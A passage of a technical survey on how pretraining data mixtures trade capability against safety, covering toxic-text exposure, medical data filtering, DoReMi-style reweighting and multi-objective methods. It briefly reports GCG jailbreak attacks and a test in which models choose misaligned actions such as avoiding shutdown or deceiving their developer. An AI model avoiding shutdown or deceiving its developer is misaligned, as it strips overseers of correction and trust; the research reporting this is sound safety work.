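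We can now read off the frontier for each stage and each toxicity test:

| Stage | Frontier on ToxiGen and loss | Frontier on RealToxicityPrompts and loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training (0% and 10% only) | 0% | 0% |
| After SFT | 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% | 0%, 5%, 10% |
| After DPO | 5%, 10%, 15% | 5%, 10% |

The clean mixture dominates before post-training but is dominated after DPO. Changing the toxicity test from ToxiGen to RealToxicityPrompts has a smaller effect. It removes the 15% mixture from the frontier, because that mixture is slightly less toxic than the 10% one on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

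Small differences determine whether some of these mixtures are on the frontier. The 15% mixture drops out after DPO because of a 0.17-point difference in toxicity. The clean mixture drops out because its loss of 2.71 is 0.01 higher than that of the 5% mixture, and a loss of 2.69 would put it back on the frontier. The published rows for SFT and DPO have no error bars. The drop in toxicity after DPO is much harder to attribute to chance. Going from 0% to 10% 4chan lowers the score by 11 points on ToxiGen and by almost 17 on RealToxicityPrompts. After SFT, the same change lowers the score by only about two points on either test, so the benefit of the toxic text depends heavily on which post-training the developer plans to use.

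The frontier also depends on the capability measure. Li and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to compare checkpoints trained on equal numbers of tokens. Accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%. On that measure, the clean mixture no longer dominates the 10% mixture, even before post-training. Every share from 0% to 20% would be on the frontier, since toxicity and accuracy both rise with the share of 4chan text. However, the differences are small, and the scores are low for a test with four options per question, where guessing would give about 25%.

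### More toxic text also meant more text

Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant and added 4chan posts on top, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. This rules out a shortage of clean text as the cause of any harm. A developer with a fixed token budget faces a somewhat different choice, because each forum post replaces other data.

The design favours the toxic mixtures, because those models were trained on as much clean text as the clean model, plus the 4chan text. A fairer comparison would train the clean model on the same number of extra tokens from C4. Its loss after DPO would probably then be slightly below 2.71, which would be enough to return it to the frontier. More clean text seems unlikely to remove the large difference in toxicity. The safer conclusion from the DPO results is therefore that some mixture containing 4chan text is on the frontier, while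 it remains open whether the mixture with none is also on it.

A third safety measure shows the same pattern, but weakly. Li and colleagues attacked the models with GCG, a method that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 82% for the 10% model. With strong steering, those rates fell to 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 prompts. The 10% model has a much higher loss at that steering strength, so neither steered model dominates the other.

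### Why exposure might make toxicity easier to remove

The explanation that Li and colleagues propose begins with superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than dimensions has to let the directions for different concepts overlap. For a feature i with direction vᵢ, a vector of length one, they define its entanglement as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

This is the largest absolute cosine similarity between the feature's direction and any other. If the direction for toxicity nearly coincides with the direction for a harmless feature, steering the model away from toxicity also disturbs the harmless feature. A model trained on little toxic text may have no separate direction for toxicity.

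They first tried this on a tiny transformer with four dimensions and twelve features. When they added training data for an underrepresented group of features, the entanglement of those features fell towards the average of the rest, about 0.8. They then trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's activations) on each attention head of the real models to separate toxic from non-toxic statements. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.18. The difference was most visible among the most accurate heads, which are the ones that steering uses.

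This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't account for some of the data. The probes compare the clean model with the 25% model, whereas toxicity under steering was lowest at 10% and then rose again. Better separation can't be the whole explanation if the benefit shrinks as the 4chan share grows. Lower entanglement should also mean that steering raises the loss less, yet medium steering raised it by 0.23 in the 10% model and only 0.12 in the clean model. Perhaps the same nominal strength steers the 10% model more strongly, since its toxicity also fell by much more. The 10% model's advantage is clearest with weak steering, which raised both losses by 0.03 but lowered ToxiGen toxicity by 33 points in the 10% model and five in the clean one.

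### Removing medical text

In the second experiment, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed text from the pretraining data to test whether filtering can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. They could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. The goal was a model that is bad at medicine, the "forget" domain, and good at everything else, the "retain" domain, which includes the closely related field of biology. One objective is therefore the reverse of the usual one, since a high loss on medical text counts as success.

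They compared two kinds of filter. A document filter discards whole documents that a classifier labels as medical. A token filter targets only the medical tokens within a document, and they built two versions. With loss masking, the model still receives the medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them.

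The difference matters because medical text is scattered across documents. By their classifier, only about 23% of the training documents contained no medical tokens. In the documents that the document filter flagged, only about half of the tokens were medical. A document filter therefore removes a lot of harmless text and still lets medical text through.

Rathi and Radford varied the classifier's threshold so that the filters removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. They trained a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered dataset and compared its loss on medical papers with its loss on biology papers. Token filtering dominated document filtering because it consistently gave a lower biology loss at the same medical loss. Stricter filtering also raised the loss on other subjects, as expected when half of the text is removed.

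A document filter changes the mixture in the usual sense, by lowering the share of medical documents, but a token filter selects individual tokens within documents, so no choice of document shares could reproduce its effect. A frontier over mixtures is only the best that a developer can do with a given division of the text into domains, and a method that divides the text more finely may beat every point on it.

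### Loss, multiple choice and free response

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. Suppose an unfiltered model's medical loss follows the power law L = kC^(−α), where C is training compute and k and α are constants. A filtered model trained with compute C_f reaches a higher loss, L_f. The unfiltered model would reach L_f with compute C_b = (k/L_f)^(1/α), and the slowdown is C_f/C_b. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and around 30-fold with document filtering. Both slowdowns increased with model size.

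These slowdowns differ by more than the losses they are computed from. If α were 0.05, a value invented for illustration, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss 56% above the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown to a loss 19% above it. At a fixed training budget, slowdown is a rescaling of medical loss, so both metrics give the same frontier.

Loss also favours token filtering because, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge, loss masking removes the training signal for exactly the quantity that the test measures. So they also gave their largest models exam questions and open-ended questions.

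The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. Token filtering gave somewhat lower scores than document filtering on MedQA-USMLE and on the medical parts of MMLU. But once two models score near chance on a multiple-choice test, their scores can't distinguish a 30-fold slowdown from a 7,000-fold one. If the models tie on medicine, the one that is better at biology dominates. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores, so a developer who used only MedMCQA to measure medical knowledge might well have preferred document filtering.

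The methods differed again on open-ended questions, which came from HealthSearchQA, a collection of common health searches. Another language model graded the answers. Token filtering reduced the rate of correct answers by a factor of 10 to 20, and relevance and coherence by a factor of three or four. Document filtering had a smaller effect. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, for example, the document-filtered model gave advice about temperatures below 40°F, apparently taking "cold" to mean the weather. Answers to general, non-medical requests were about as good as before, although that comparison used only one seed.

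The format of the test can also change which method looks safer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares filtering biological-threat text out of pretraining with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful content. Both had similarly minor effects on general capability. Circuit breaking looked slightly safer on multiple-choice questions about biological threats, but filtering looked slightly safer when the model had to assign probabilities to answers without seeing the options.

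For a model with public weights, a better safety measure may be how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford compared their filters with RMU, a method that scrambles a trained model's representations of a subject, and found that this measure reversed the ranking of RMU and token removal. Right after treatment, RMU looked far safer because its model's medical loss was about three times that of the model with token removal. But at 1.8 billion parameters, restoring normal medical performance took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token removal as after RMU.

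Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use the same measure but go beyond filtering. During pretraining on filtered text, they interleave steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to reach an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone. Strengthening these steps can also raise the loss on the text they want the model to learn, so varying their strength traces out a trade-off. That trade-off became more favourable as the models grew.

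### Why missing medical text did not prevent refusal

The toxicity experiment suggests that post-training can suppress a kind of content only if the model was pretrained on it. If so, a model pretrained on little medical text should be hard to train to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their chat models to refuse health questions and answer general ones, using three seeds per model.

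The result depended on the filter. The model with token removal refused new health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more general questions. The loss-masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model generalized badly, refusing general questions almost as often as health questions, though it did somewhat better when trained to output a single refusal symbol instead of a sentence. So token filtering in particular left refusal training intact, but less exposure isn't harmless in general.

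Rathi and Radford think the two experiments require different abilities from the model. To refuse medical questions, it only has to detect unfamiliar words. A toxic sentence can consist entirely of familiar words, so recognizing it requires understanding how they are used. Their probe results support this explanation. Filtered models were almost as good as unfiltered ones at separating medical from non-medical text, and the gap closed with scale. They were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, which requires some knowledge of both. The explanation might also account for the poor result for document filtering, since scattered medical text would make it harder to separate familiar from unfamiliar words, but nobody has tested that directly.

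The test was also fairly easy because it counted any refusal of a health question as correct, even if the question was whether lung cancer can be cured. A developer worried about biological weapons would want the model to refuse a few dangerous questions and answer the many harmless, related ones.

Lee, Han and Yun studied that finer distinction in *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), and their results favour keeping the knowledge. They trained existing models to refuse hazardous biology questions but to answer them when given a special marker that ordinary users never receive. In one experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model, they varied the fraction of marked answers that were correct from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more of the hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, turning down hazardous questions without also turning down ordinary ones (rank correlation 0.54 over 24 runs).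 This is moderate evidence, and it comes from varying the fine-tuning answers, not the pretraining mixture.

The same work shows that measuring safety by wrong answers can be misleading, because an incorrect answer can still help someone do harm. After unlearning with a method called NPO, the model answered only 2.5% of open hazardous questions correctly, compared with 5.3% for Lee and colleagues' own method. But 16.9% of the NPO model's responses contained actionable detail, such as procedures or quantities, compared with 6.9% for theirs.

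### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data also includes a lot of text about AI, much of it about AI going wrong. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied this text for models with 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered out most discussion of AI, or added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly or well. They added these documents either throughout pretraining, as about 1% of the tokens, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end.

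In each question of the safety test, the model reads about a situation and chooses between two actions, one of which is misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developer. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training, after post-training without a system prompt, and after post-training with a system prompt that tells the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Capability is the average score on seven benchmarks after post-training.

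| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, with system prompt | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% | 49% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% | 48% |
| Unfiltered + bad AI behaviour, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% | 46% |
| Unfiltered + bad AI behaviour, at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% | 49% |
| Filtered + good AI behaviour, throughout | 4.2% | 15.6% | 7.3% | 47% |
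| Filtered + good AI behaviour, at the end | 2.8% | 11.9% | 12.4% | 48% |

The third row resembles the 4chan result. Before post-training, the unfiltered mixture dominates the one with added stories of misbehaviour. Afterwards, the model trained with the added stories makes fewer misaligned choices, and neither mixture dominates the other. Other rows don't follow this pattern. When the bad examples came at the end, the model was still worse than the unfiltered one after post-training, and filtering out discussion of AI helped both before and after. Exposure to bad behaviour therefore isn't reliably useful, and good examples worked much better than bad ones.

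The last two rows show that a one-sentence system prompt can change which models are on the frontier, even when the training data stays the same. Before post-training, adding good examples at the end dominates adding them throughout, and the same is true after post-training without the system prompt. With the system prompt, the model that saw good examples throughout makes the fewest misaligned choices in the table, so it joins the frontier.

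Tice and colleagues trained one model per mixture, at about 20,000 GPU-hours each, so differences of a point or two in capability may be due to chance. The models trained on the synthetic text throughout also received about ten times as much of it, which makes it hard to separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

### When the text arrives

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe text. Later they added harmful material that they had rewritten with warnings and context, along with examples of refusals. In some versions they also tagged harmful passages with a special marker. Average capability was 37.2% when the switch came at the very start, 36.7% when it came after 20% of the tokens, 35.6% when it came after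 60%, and 36.1% when it never came.

With ordinary sampling, the models that switched after 20% or 60% were generally the safest, and before instruction tuning the model that never switched was the least safe. The model that switched at the start has the highest capability, so it is on the frontier along with at least one of the later-switching models. With SafeBeam, a decoding method that drops candidate continuations when the model predicts that the harmful-content marker will come next, the model that switched at the start was also the safest. It then dominates the other three, and the trade-off disappears. Under the GCG attack, the models that switched after 20% or 60% were more robust even with SafeBeam, so the trade-off returns.

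In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) varied only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining for a one-billion-parameter model. One copy ended on ordinary web text and the other on text about safety, including harmful requests with critiques of unsafe answers. After identical SFT, the two copies were within about a point of each other on refusal, capability and instruction following, so a developer who measured only these would have judged them equal.

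The two copies then diverged after identical DPO. Across three tests, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points for the web-text copy and 24.0 for the safety-text copy. The benefit of the safety text was 16.2 points on the unsafe prompts in XSTest but only 3.3 on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, the public collection that Li and colleagues also used. DPO on this data lowered toxicity in their models, but here it made models much less willing to refuse. The comparison is loose because the models and the earlier fine-tuning were different, but whether a model is "safer after DPO" could depend on whether the developer measures toxicity or refusal.

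The order of the text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, and the protection appeared only when the safety text came last. For filtering, the early part of training seems to matter more. When Rathi and Radford started filtering only after 40% of training, it was roughly ten times less effective. Two models with the same mixture weights over all of pretraining can therefore end up at different points, and a frontier estimated with one ordering of the data may not hold for another.

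## What DoReMi-style reweighting can and cannot tell you

In the experiments above, people chose the mixtures by hand. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) chooses one automatically, using two small training runs and no benchmark scores. It tracks a separate loss for each domain, but it combines those losses into a single score and returns one mixture rather than a frontier.

### How DoReMi finds a mixture

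1. Train a small reference model on a starting mixture, such as the dataset's default. Its loss on each domain indicates how hard that domain is for a model of this size.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size, sampling equally from all domains. At every step, compute each domain's excess loss, which is how far the proxy's loss is above the reference model's. DoReMi counts any token on which the proxy does better as zero.
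3. Raise the weights of domains with high excess loss, then update the proxy's parameters to reduce the weighted sum of the domain losses.
4. Average the weights over all the steps. These averages become the mixture weights for the full-size model.

If domain i has weight αᵢ and excess loss λᵢ, the update in the third step is

αᵢ ← (1 − c) · αᵢ exp(ηλᵢ) / Σⱼ αⱼ exp(ηλⱼ) + c/k

where k is the number of domains. Xie and colleagues set the step size η to 1 and c to 0.001, which keeps every weight above zero. Here is one update with three domains and invented losses, assuming that the proxy is worse than the reference model on every token:

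| Domain | Proxy loss | Reference loss | Excess loss | Old weight | Old weight × exp(excess) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.450 | 0.316 |
| Code | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.607 | 0.426 |
| Forum posts | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.368 | 0.258 |

Code gains the most weight even though it has the lowest loss, because the reference model's loss on code is well below the proxy's, so the proxy could still improve a lot. Forum posts have the highest loss but lose weight, because the reference model's loss on them is almost as high as the proxy's. If the excess losses stayed the same for ten steps, code would end up with about 95% of the weight. In practice, its excess loss falls as the proxy learns code, and the weight moves to other domains.

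Xie and colleagues ran DoReMi on the 22 domains of the Pile with two 280-million-parameter models, then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the resulting mixture. The two small runs took 8% of the compute of the large one. The share of Pile-CC, a collection of web pages, rose from 11% to 61%, while arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model had a lower loss on all 22 domains, including arXiv, than a model trained on the Pile's default mixture, so DoReMi's mixture dominated the default on these objectives. DoReMi's mixture still may not be on the frontier, since another mixture might dominate it.

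### A worst-case score

The second and third steps use group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. As *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes it, group DRO trains a model to do well on the worst possible mixture of several groups of data. For DoReMi, the problem is

min over θ, max over α, of Σᵢ αᵢ (Lᵢ(θ) − Rᵢ)

where θ stands for the proxy's parameters, Lᵢ for its loss on domain i, and Rᵢ for the reference model's loss. The sum is linear in α, so the maximum puts all the weight on the domain with the largest excess loss. The problem is therefore the same as minimizing maxᵢ (Lᵢ(θ) − Rᵢ). This is a scalarization, of a kind known as Tchebycheff scalarization.

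If a model solved DoReMi's minimax problem exactly, no other model could do better on every domain, because the other model's largest excess loss would then be smaller. Another model could still tie on the worst domain and do better elsewhere. DoReMi's final model might be beaten on every domain, because DoReMi discards the proxy model and trains a new one on the averaged domain weights.

DoReMi also uses its domain weights in two ways. During proxy training, αᵢ multiplies a loss, so it works like a preference weight. For the full-size model, it is a share of the data. The two uses give the same gradient on average, but training can still go differently. At one billion parameters, the proxy did worse on all 22 domains than an ordinary model trained on the default mixture, but a model trained on data sampled using the proxy's averaged domain weights beat that ordinary model on 19. Xie and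 colleagues suspect that the proxy did worse because of the difference between weighting losses and sampling data.

### DoGE and the average loss

Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023) objected in *DoGE* that developers usually care about average loss, whereas DoReMi tries to match a reference model on the worst domain. DoGE needs no reference model and gives more weight to a domain if training on it also reduces the loss on other domains.

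Let gⱼ be the gradient of the loss on domain j, the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest. A small training step against Σⱼ αⱼgⱼ lowers the total loss over all domains by an amount roughly proportional to Σⱼ αⱼWⱼ, where

Wⱼ = gⱼ · Σᵢ gᵢ

Suppose three domains have gradients (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.5, 1). Their sum is (1.3, 1.6), so their scores are 1.3, 2.0 and 0.95. The second domain gains the most weight because training on it helps with the other two. The third has the largest gradient but the lowest score, because it points partly against the first. DoGE multiplies each weight by an exponential of its score, rescales the weights to sum to one, and averages the weights over proxy training.

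The average and worst-case excess loss can favour different mixtures. If mixture A has excess losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 on three domains, and mixture B has 0.25 on each, A has the better average and B has the better worst case, so neither dominates the other. Optimising an exact version of DoGE's objective would select A, and doing the same with DoReMi's would select B. A developer who used only one of these objectives would not learn that the other option existed.

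### What it would take to add safety

DoReMi uses each domain's loss both to update the domain weights and to compute gradients for training the proxy model. A toxicity or refusal rate could be used to update the domain weights, but this would require sampling and scoring text at every step. It doesn't supply an ordinary gradient, because a separate judge computes the score from text the model has already generated. A high toxicity rate also doesn't indicate which domain to add, whereas a high excess loss on code leads DoReMi to add code.

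If harmful text is treated as one more domain, DoReMi gives abusive forum posts more weight when the proxy is bad at predicting them, and the model gets better at writing them. Reversing the sign of that loss creates another problem. The loss has no upper limit, so the optimizer could keep improving the score by making the model ever worse at predicting abuse. And as the 4chan experiment showed, a model that has learned more about toxic text can be easier to detoxify.

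DoGE is a better starting point because it has a variant for targets outside the training domains. That variant replaces Σᵢ gᵢ with the gradient of a target loss, such as the loss on a set of written refusals. A developer could combine the target loss with a capability loss and train one proxy model for each of several preference weights to get a rough frontier. But this frontier would still have the problems of loss on reference answers.

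In post-training, preference data already provides a suitable loss, since lowering the DPO loss on a harmlessness example pushes the model away from the harmful answer. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels et al., 2025) adapts the worst-case approach to DPO, with harmlessness as one of the tasks. It first trains a specialist model for each task, then trains a general model, focusing training on whichever task is furthest behind its specialist. This improved average performance by up to 9.42% over standard DPO with uniform mixing. The method still produces only one compromise between the tasks, and it balances preference losses, which may not track the toxicity or refusal rate that the developer cares about.

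### Following several gradients at once

DoReMi and DoGE fix the score in advance, while gradient-based multi-objective methods look for a step that improves every objective. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) applied one of these methods, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), to deep networks. At each step, MGDA finds the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the objectives' gradients, with non-negative weights summing to one.

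Take two objectives with gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1). The plain average is (0.5, 0.5), and a small step against it lowers the first loss but leaves the second almost unchanged, because (0.5, 0.5) · (−1, 1) = 0. MGDA uses weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which give (0.2, 0.6). The dot product of this vector with each gradient is 0.4, so a small step against it lowers both losses equally.

Impartial multi-task learning (IMTL) combines the gradients so that the result's projection onto each gradient direction has the same length. In the same example, its weights are about 0.41 and 0.59. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) shows that IMTL reduces to equal weights when there are two objectives and their gradients have equal length.

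If the shortest vector in MGDA has length zero, no small step improves all the objectives at once, and the model is at a Pareto stationary point. Sener and Koltun note that such a point need not be Pareto optimal. Suppose both losses have a shallow dip at one setting of the parameters and a deeper dip at another. A model in the shallow dip can't improve by a small step, but the model in the deeper dip dominates it. If every loss were convex, another model could dominate a Pareto stationary one only if the two tied on some objectives, but neural network losses aren't convex.

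Even if the point is on the frontier, the developer has little control over where on the frontier it lies. MGDA "can converge to any point on the Pareto set without explicit control", according to *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021). IMTL has the same weakness. In an example from *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025) with losses x² + (y − 1)² and x² + (y + 1)², IMTL can stop at (0, 0.9), where the losses are 0.01 and 3.61, although both are 1 at the balanced point (0, 0). A counterexample in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) shows that with three or more objectives, an IMTL step can even conflict with every gradient unless the method first rescales the gradients to equal length.

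MGDA's guarantee concerns small changes to the parameters of one model, whereas a Pareto frontier over data mixtures compares models trained on different mixtures. A proxy model's reaching a stationary point is therefore little evidence that no other mixture dominates the one given by its averaged domain weights.

### Phan's experiments

Phan's *Revisiting Data Mixing Through the Lens of Multi-Objective Optimization* uses MGDA and IMTL to choose mixtures. It starts with a toy problem that has two objectives and the frontier f₂ = 1 − f₁². This frontier bulges away from the ideal corner where both objectives are zero, so minimizing a weighted sum always selects one of its ends. For example, with both weights at 0.5, the sum is 0.5 at either end and 0.625 at f₁ = 0.5.

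From 100 random starting points on the toy problem, ordinary training, DoReMi and DoGE mostly favoured f₁, the easier objective. MGDA and IMTL also reached points with low f₂. The DoReMi result is a little surprising, since minimizing the larger of f₁ and f₂ would lead to the middle of the frontier, where both are about 0.618. The reference values or the optimizer may explain this, so the result isn't strong evidence against worst-case scores in general.

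For language models, Phan trained an 82-million-parameter proxy for 10,000 steps, averaged the weights that MGDA or IMTL gave to the domain losses, and used the averages to train a larger model. A hybrid version samples all domains equally and applies the weights to the losses, which removes the mismatch between proxy and full-size training. The larger models for the Pile had one billion parameters. Their size is unclear for SlimPajama, a web-heavy collection with seven domains, because the set-up description lists one billion parameters and the results caption lists 210 million. The table shows perplexity averaged equally over domains (lower is better). BiMix, like RegMix, fits predictors to earlier training runs.

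| Method | The Pile | SlimPajama |
|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 12.71 | 13.66 |
| DoReMi | 13.03 | 13.29 |
| DoGE | 15.36 | 17.75 |
| RegMix | 13.00 | 12.94 |
| BiMix | 11.69 | 12.92 |
| MGDA | 11.75 | 12.81 |
| IMTL | 11.66 | 12.81 |
| Hybrid MGDA | 11.42 | 12.75 |
| Hybrid IMTL | 11.32 | 12.74 |

Phan's text doesn't quite match these numbers. It describes RegMix as better than the original mixture, but RegMix is worse on the Pile (13.00 against 12.71). It also describes DoReMi as worse than the original, which is true on the Pile but not on SlimPajama.

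The hybrid methods have the lowest perplexity on both datasets, possibly just because their mixtures are more even. Equal shares of the Pile's 22 domains would be 4.5% each. IMTL's weights run from 3.7% to 6.2% and MGDA's from 2.4% to 7.4%, while the original mixture ranges from 0.3% to 12.5%. A score that counts every domain equally tends to be better when the mixture includes enough data from the small ones. Phan's comparison doesn't include a model trained on equal shares with equally weighted losses, so we can't tell how much MGDA and IMTL add.

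Phan's figure of 17.75 for DoGE may reflect one implementation more than the effect of minimizing average loss. In Phan's proxy runs on SlimPajama, DoGE gave about 50% of the weight to GitHub and less than 1% to C4. Fan and colleagues used the same proxy size and dataset, but in their run GitHub's weight stayed low and C4 was one of the two most heavily weighted domains.

The best mixture changes when capability is measured differently. On the average of 16 language and reasoning tasks, a model trained only on Pile-CC scored highest at 48.6, compared with 48.3 for both hybrid methods and 47.3 for the original Pile mixture. Training on one domain is about as unbalanced as a mixture can be, so the Pile-CC model would presumably do badly on average perplexity across the Pile.

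The average also hides trade-offs. Phan trained seven 155-million-parameter models on Wikipedia text in 13 languages, using the original mixture, DoReMi, DoGE and the four versions of MGDA and IMTL. Hybrid IMTL had the lowest average perplexity, 5.69 against 5.95 for the original mixture, but it was worse than the original mixture in Catalan, German, English, Spanish and French, and better in the other eight languages. If each language is a separate objective, none of the seven models dominates another, so all seven are on the frontier. Choosing the model with the best average gives a point of perplexity in Catalan the same weight as a point in Chinese.

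Rerunning these methods with random restarts probably wouldn't help a developer map the frontier. When Phan varied the proxy's size and training length on SlimPajama, each domain's share under IMTL had a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, so new runs would give nearly the same mixture. EPO, which takes a desired ratio between the objectives, looks more promising. It reached different parts of the toy frontier when Phan changed the ratio, but the language-model comparisons don't include it.

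### How the methods have held up

DoReMi's output depends heavily on how the proxy model is set up and trained. DoReMi gave Pile-CC 61% of the mixture in Xie and colleagues' run, but 5% when Phan used a smaller proxy and a different tokenizer. In *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), Albalak, Pan and colleagues found that the published DoReMi weights gave 0.7% worse perplexity than the Pile's default mixture with their tokenizer, while weights recomputed for that tokenizer gave 2.6% better perplexity. The weights also depend on how long the proxy trains. In *Chameleon* (2025), DoReMi's weight for arXiv fell from 25% after 1,000 proxy steps to 6% after 10,000.

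Equal shares, which need no proxy, are often hard to beat. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of SlimPajama domains and allowed each method its full number of extra runs. DoReMi beat equal shares on three of the six combinations, and DoGE beat them on one. In the worst case, DoReMi's perplexity was 6.9 points higher than that of equal shares. They attribute DoReMi's results to its implicit assumption that training on a domain helps only that domain. DoGE allows for effects between domains, but its estimates of them were often inaccurate. *HERMES* (2026) compared DoReMi's weights with equal weights over 256 groups of text, using four ways of grouping. DoReMi lowered average accuracy by 1 to 2.6 percentage points in three cases and made almost no difference in the fourth.

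Equal shares work less well when domain sizes are very uneven, because the model sees the small domains many times. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) compared nine existing methods on models from 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters. UniMax, which makes the shares as equal as it can while limiting how often any text repeats, performed best. It beat three versions of DoReMi when data was plentiful and when it was scarce.

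### When one compromise is enough

A single compromise mixture can be enough when the objectives are all domain losses and the developer has no strong preference between them. The developer then mainly needs to know whether the new mixture beats the current one. If it improves every domain, as Xie and colleagues reported for all 22 of theirs, there is no need to weigh one domain against another. It makes sense to try equal shares or UniMax first, since they take almost no compute, and to rerun DoReMi if the tokenizer or the set of domains changes.

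A worst-case score also suits a developer who needs a model to meet a minimum standard in every domain, such as acceptable performance in each of 13 languages. In Albalak and colleagues' comparison of four mixtures, the recomputed DoReMi weights were neither best nor worst on 17 of the Pile's 22 domains, which is roughly what one would want from such a score.

A developer who has decided how much capability to give up for a given gain in safety, or has set a safety limit, also needs a training signal that reflects that decision, and domain losses don't provide one. DoReMi's mixture can still be a useful candidate, because the developer can train a model on it, measure the model's toxicity, over-refusal and capability, and plot the results alongside those for other mixtures.

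## Planning the training runs

The three-step procedure from the introduction keeps each proxy model's mixture fixed during training, so the developer must decide in advance how many proxies to train, how large to make them, and which mixtures to use. DoReMi and the gradient methods instead change the mixture while a proxy trains.

### The seven choices in Olmix

*Olmix* compares these decisions systematically. Chen and colleagues developed it while pretraining the Olmo 3 models, after finding that published methods contradicted each other. Those methods' proxy models ranged from one million to about 400 million parameters, and one method used four proxy runs while another used 512. Chen and colleagues identified seven choices and tested them one at a time. In most experiments, the domains were 24 topics from a web corpus, and the target was a one-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion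 tokens. The score was bits per byte, a length-adjusted loss on reference answers, averaged over 52 tasks, so lower is better.

| Choice | Recommendation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the proxy models | At least 15 million parameters | Rank correlation with the target model was about 0.89 or higher, against 0.73 at one million |
| Number of proxy runs | At least 3(m + 1) for m domains | Little improvement from further runs |
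| Mixtures for the proxy runs | Random mixtures centred on the domains' natural proportions or on a known good mixture | Final scores of 0.765 and 0.763, against 0.797 when centred on a bad mixture |
| Type of surrogate | Log-linear law | Best fit with 75 or more runs, and best final score |
| Number of surrogates | One per task | Final score of 0.765, against 0.774 for a single surrogate of the average |
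| Limits on repeated data | Apply them when optimizing the mixture, not when choosing proxy runs | Final score of 0.765, against 0.786 with limits at both stages |
| Optimizer | Exact solution, with a penalty for moving away from the natural proportions | Better final score than an exact solution without the penalty or a random search |

The best surrogate in the comparison depended on the number of runs, which helps explain why earlier papers disagreed about which one to use. With 25 runs, a power law from BiMix gave the best predictions. The log-linear law, the exponential formula from the introduction, consistently predicted best from 75 runs onward. LightGBM, the decision-tree method that RegMix uses, needed more than 118 runs to fit well.

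Fitting one surrogate per task also improved the predictions. Their correlation with the measured results was 0.983, compared with 0.866 for a single surrogate fitted to the average.

The limit on repeated data is

share of domain j ≤ k × Nⱼ / R

where Nⱼ is the number of tokens available in the domain, R is the number of tokens in the full training run, and k is the largest acceptable number of passes over the data. Chen and colleagues set k to 4. If a forum domain has 10 billion tokens and the full run uses one trillion, the forum share can be at most 4%.

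Chen and colleagues got better results when they trained proxies on mixtures that break this limit. Staying within it meant discarding many random mixtures, and they suggest that the remaining ones covered too little of the simplex.

The optimizer's penalty guards against errors in the surrogate by pulling the chosen mixture towards the natural proportions. It needs more care when the goal is to estimate a frontier, because it would pull the estimated frontier away from the safest mixtures if those are far from the natural proportions.

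### How many runs

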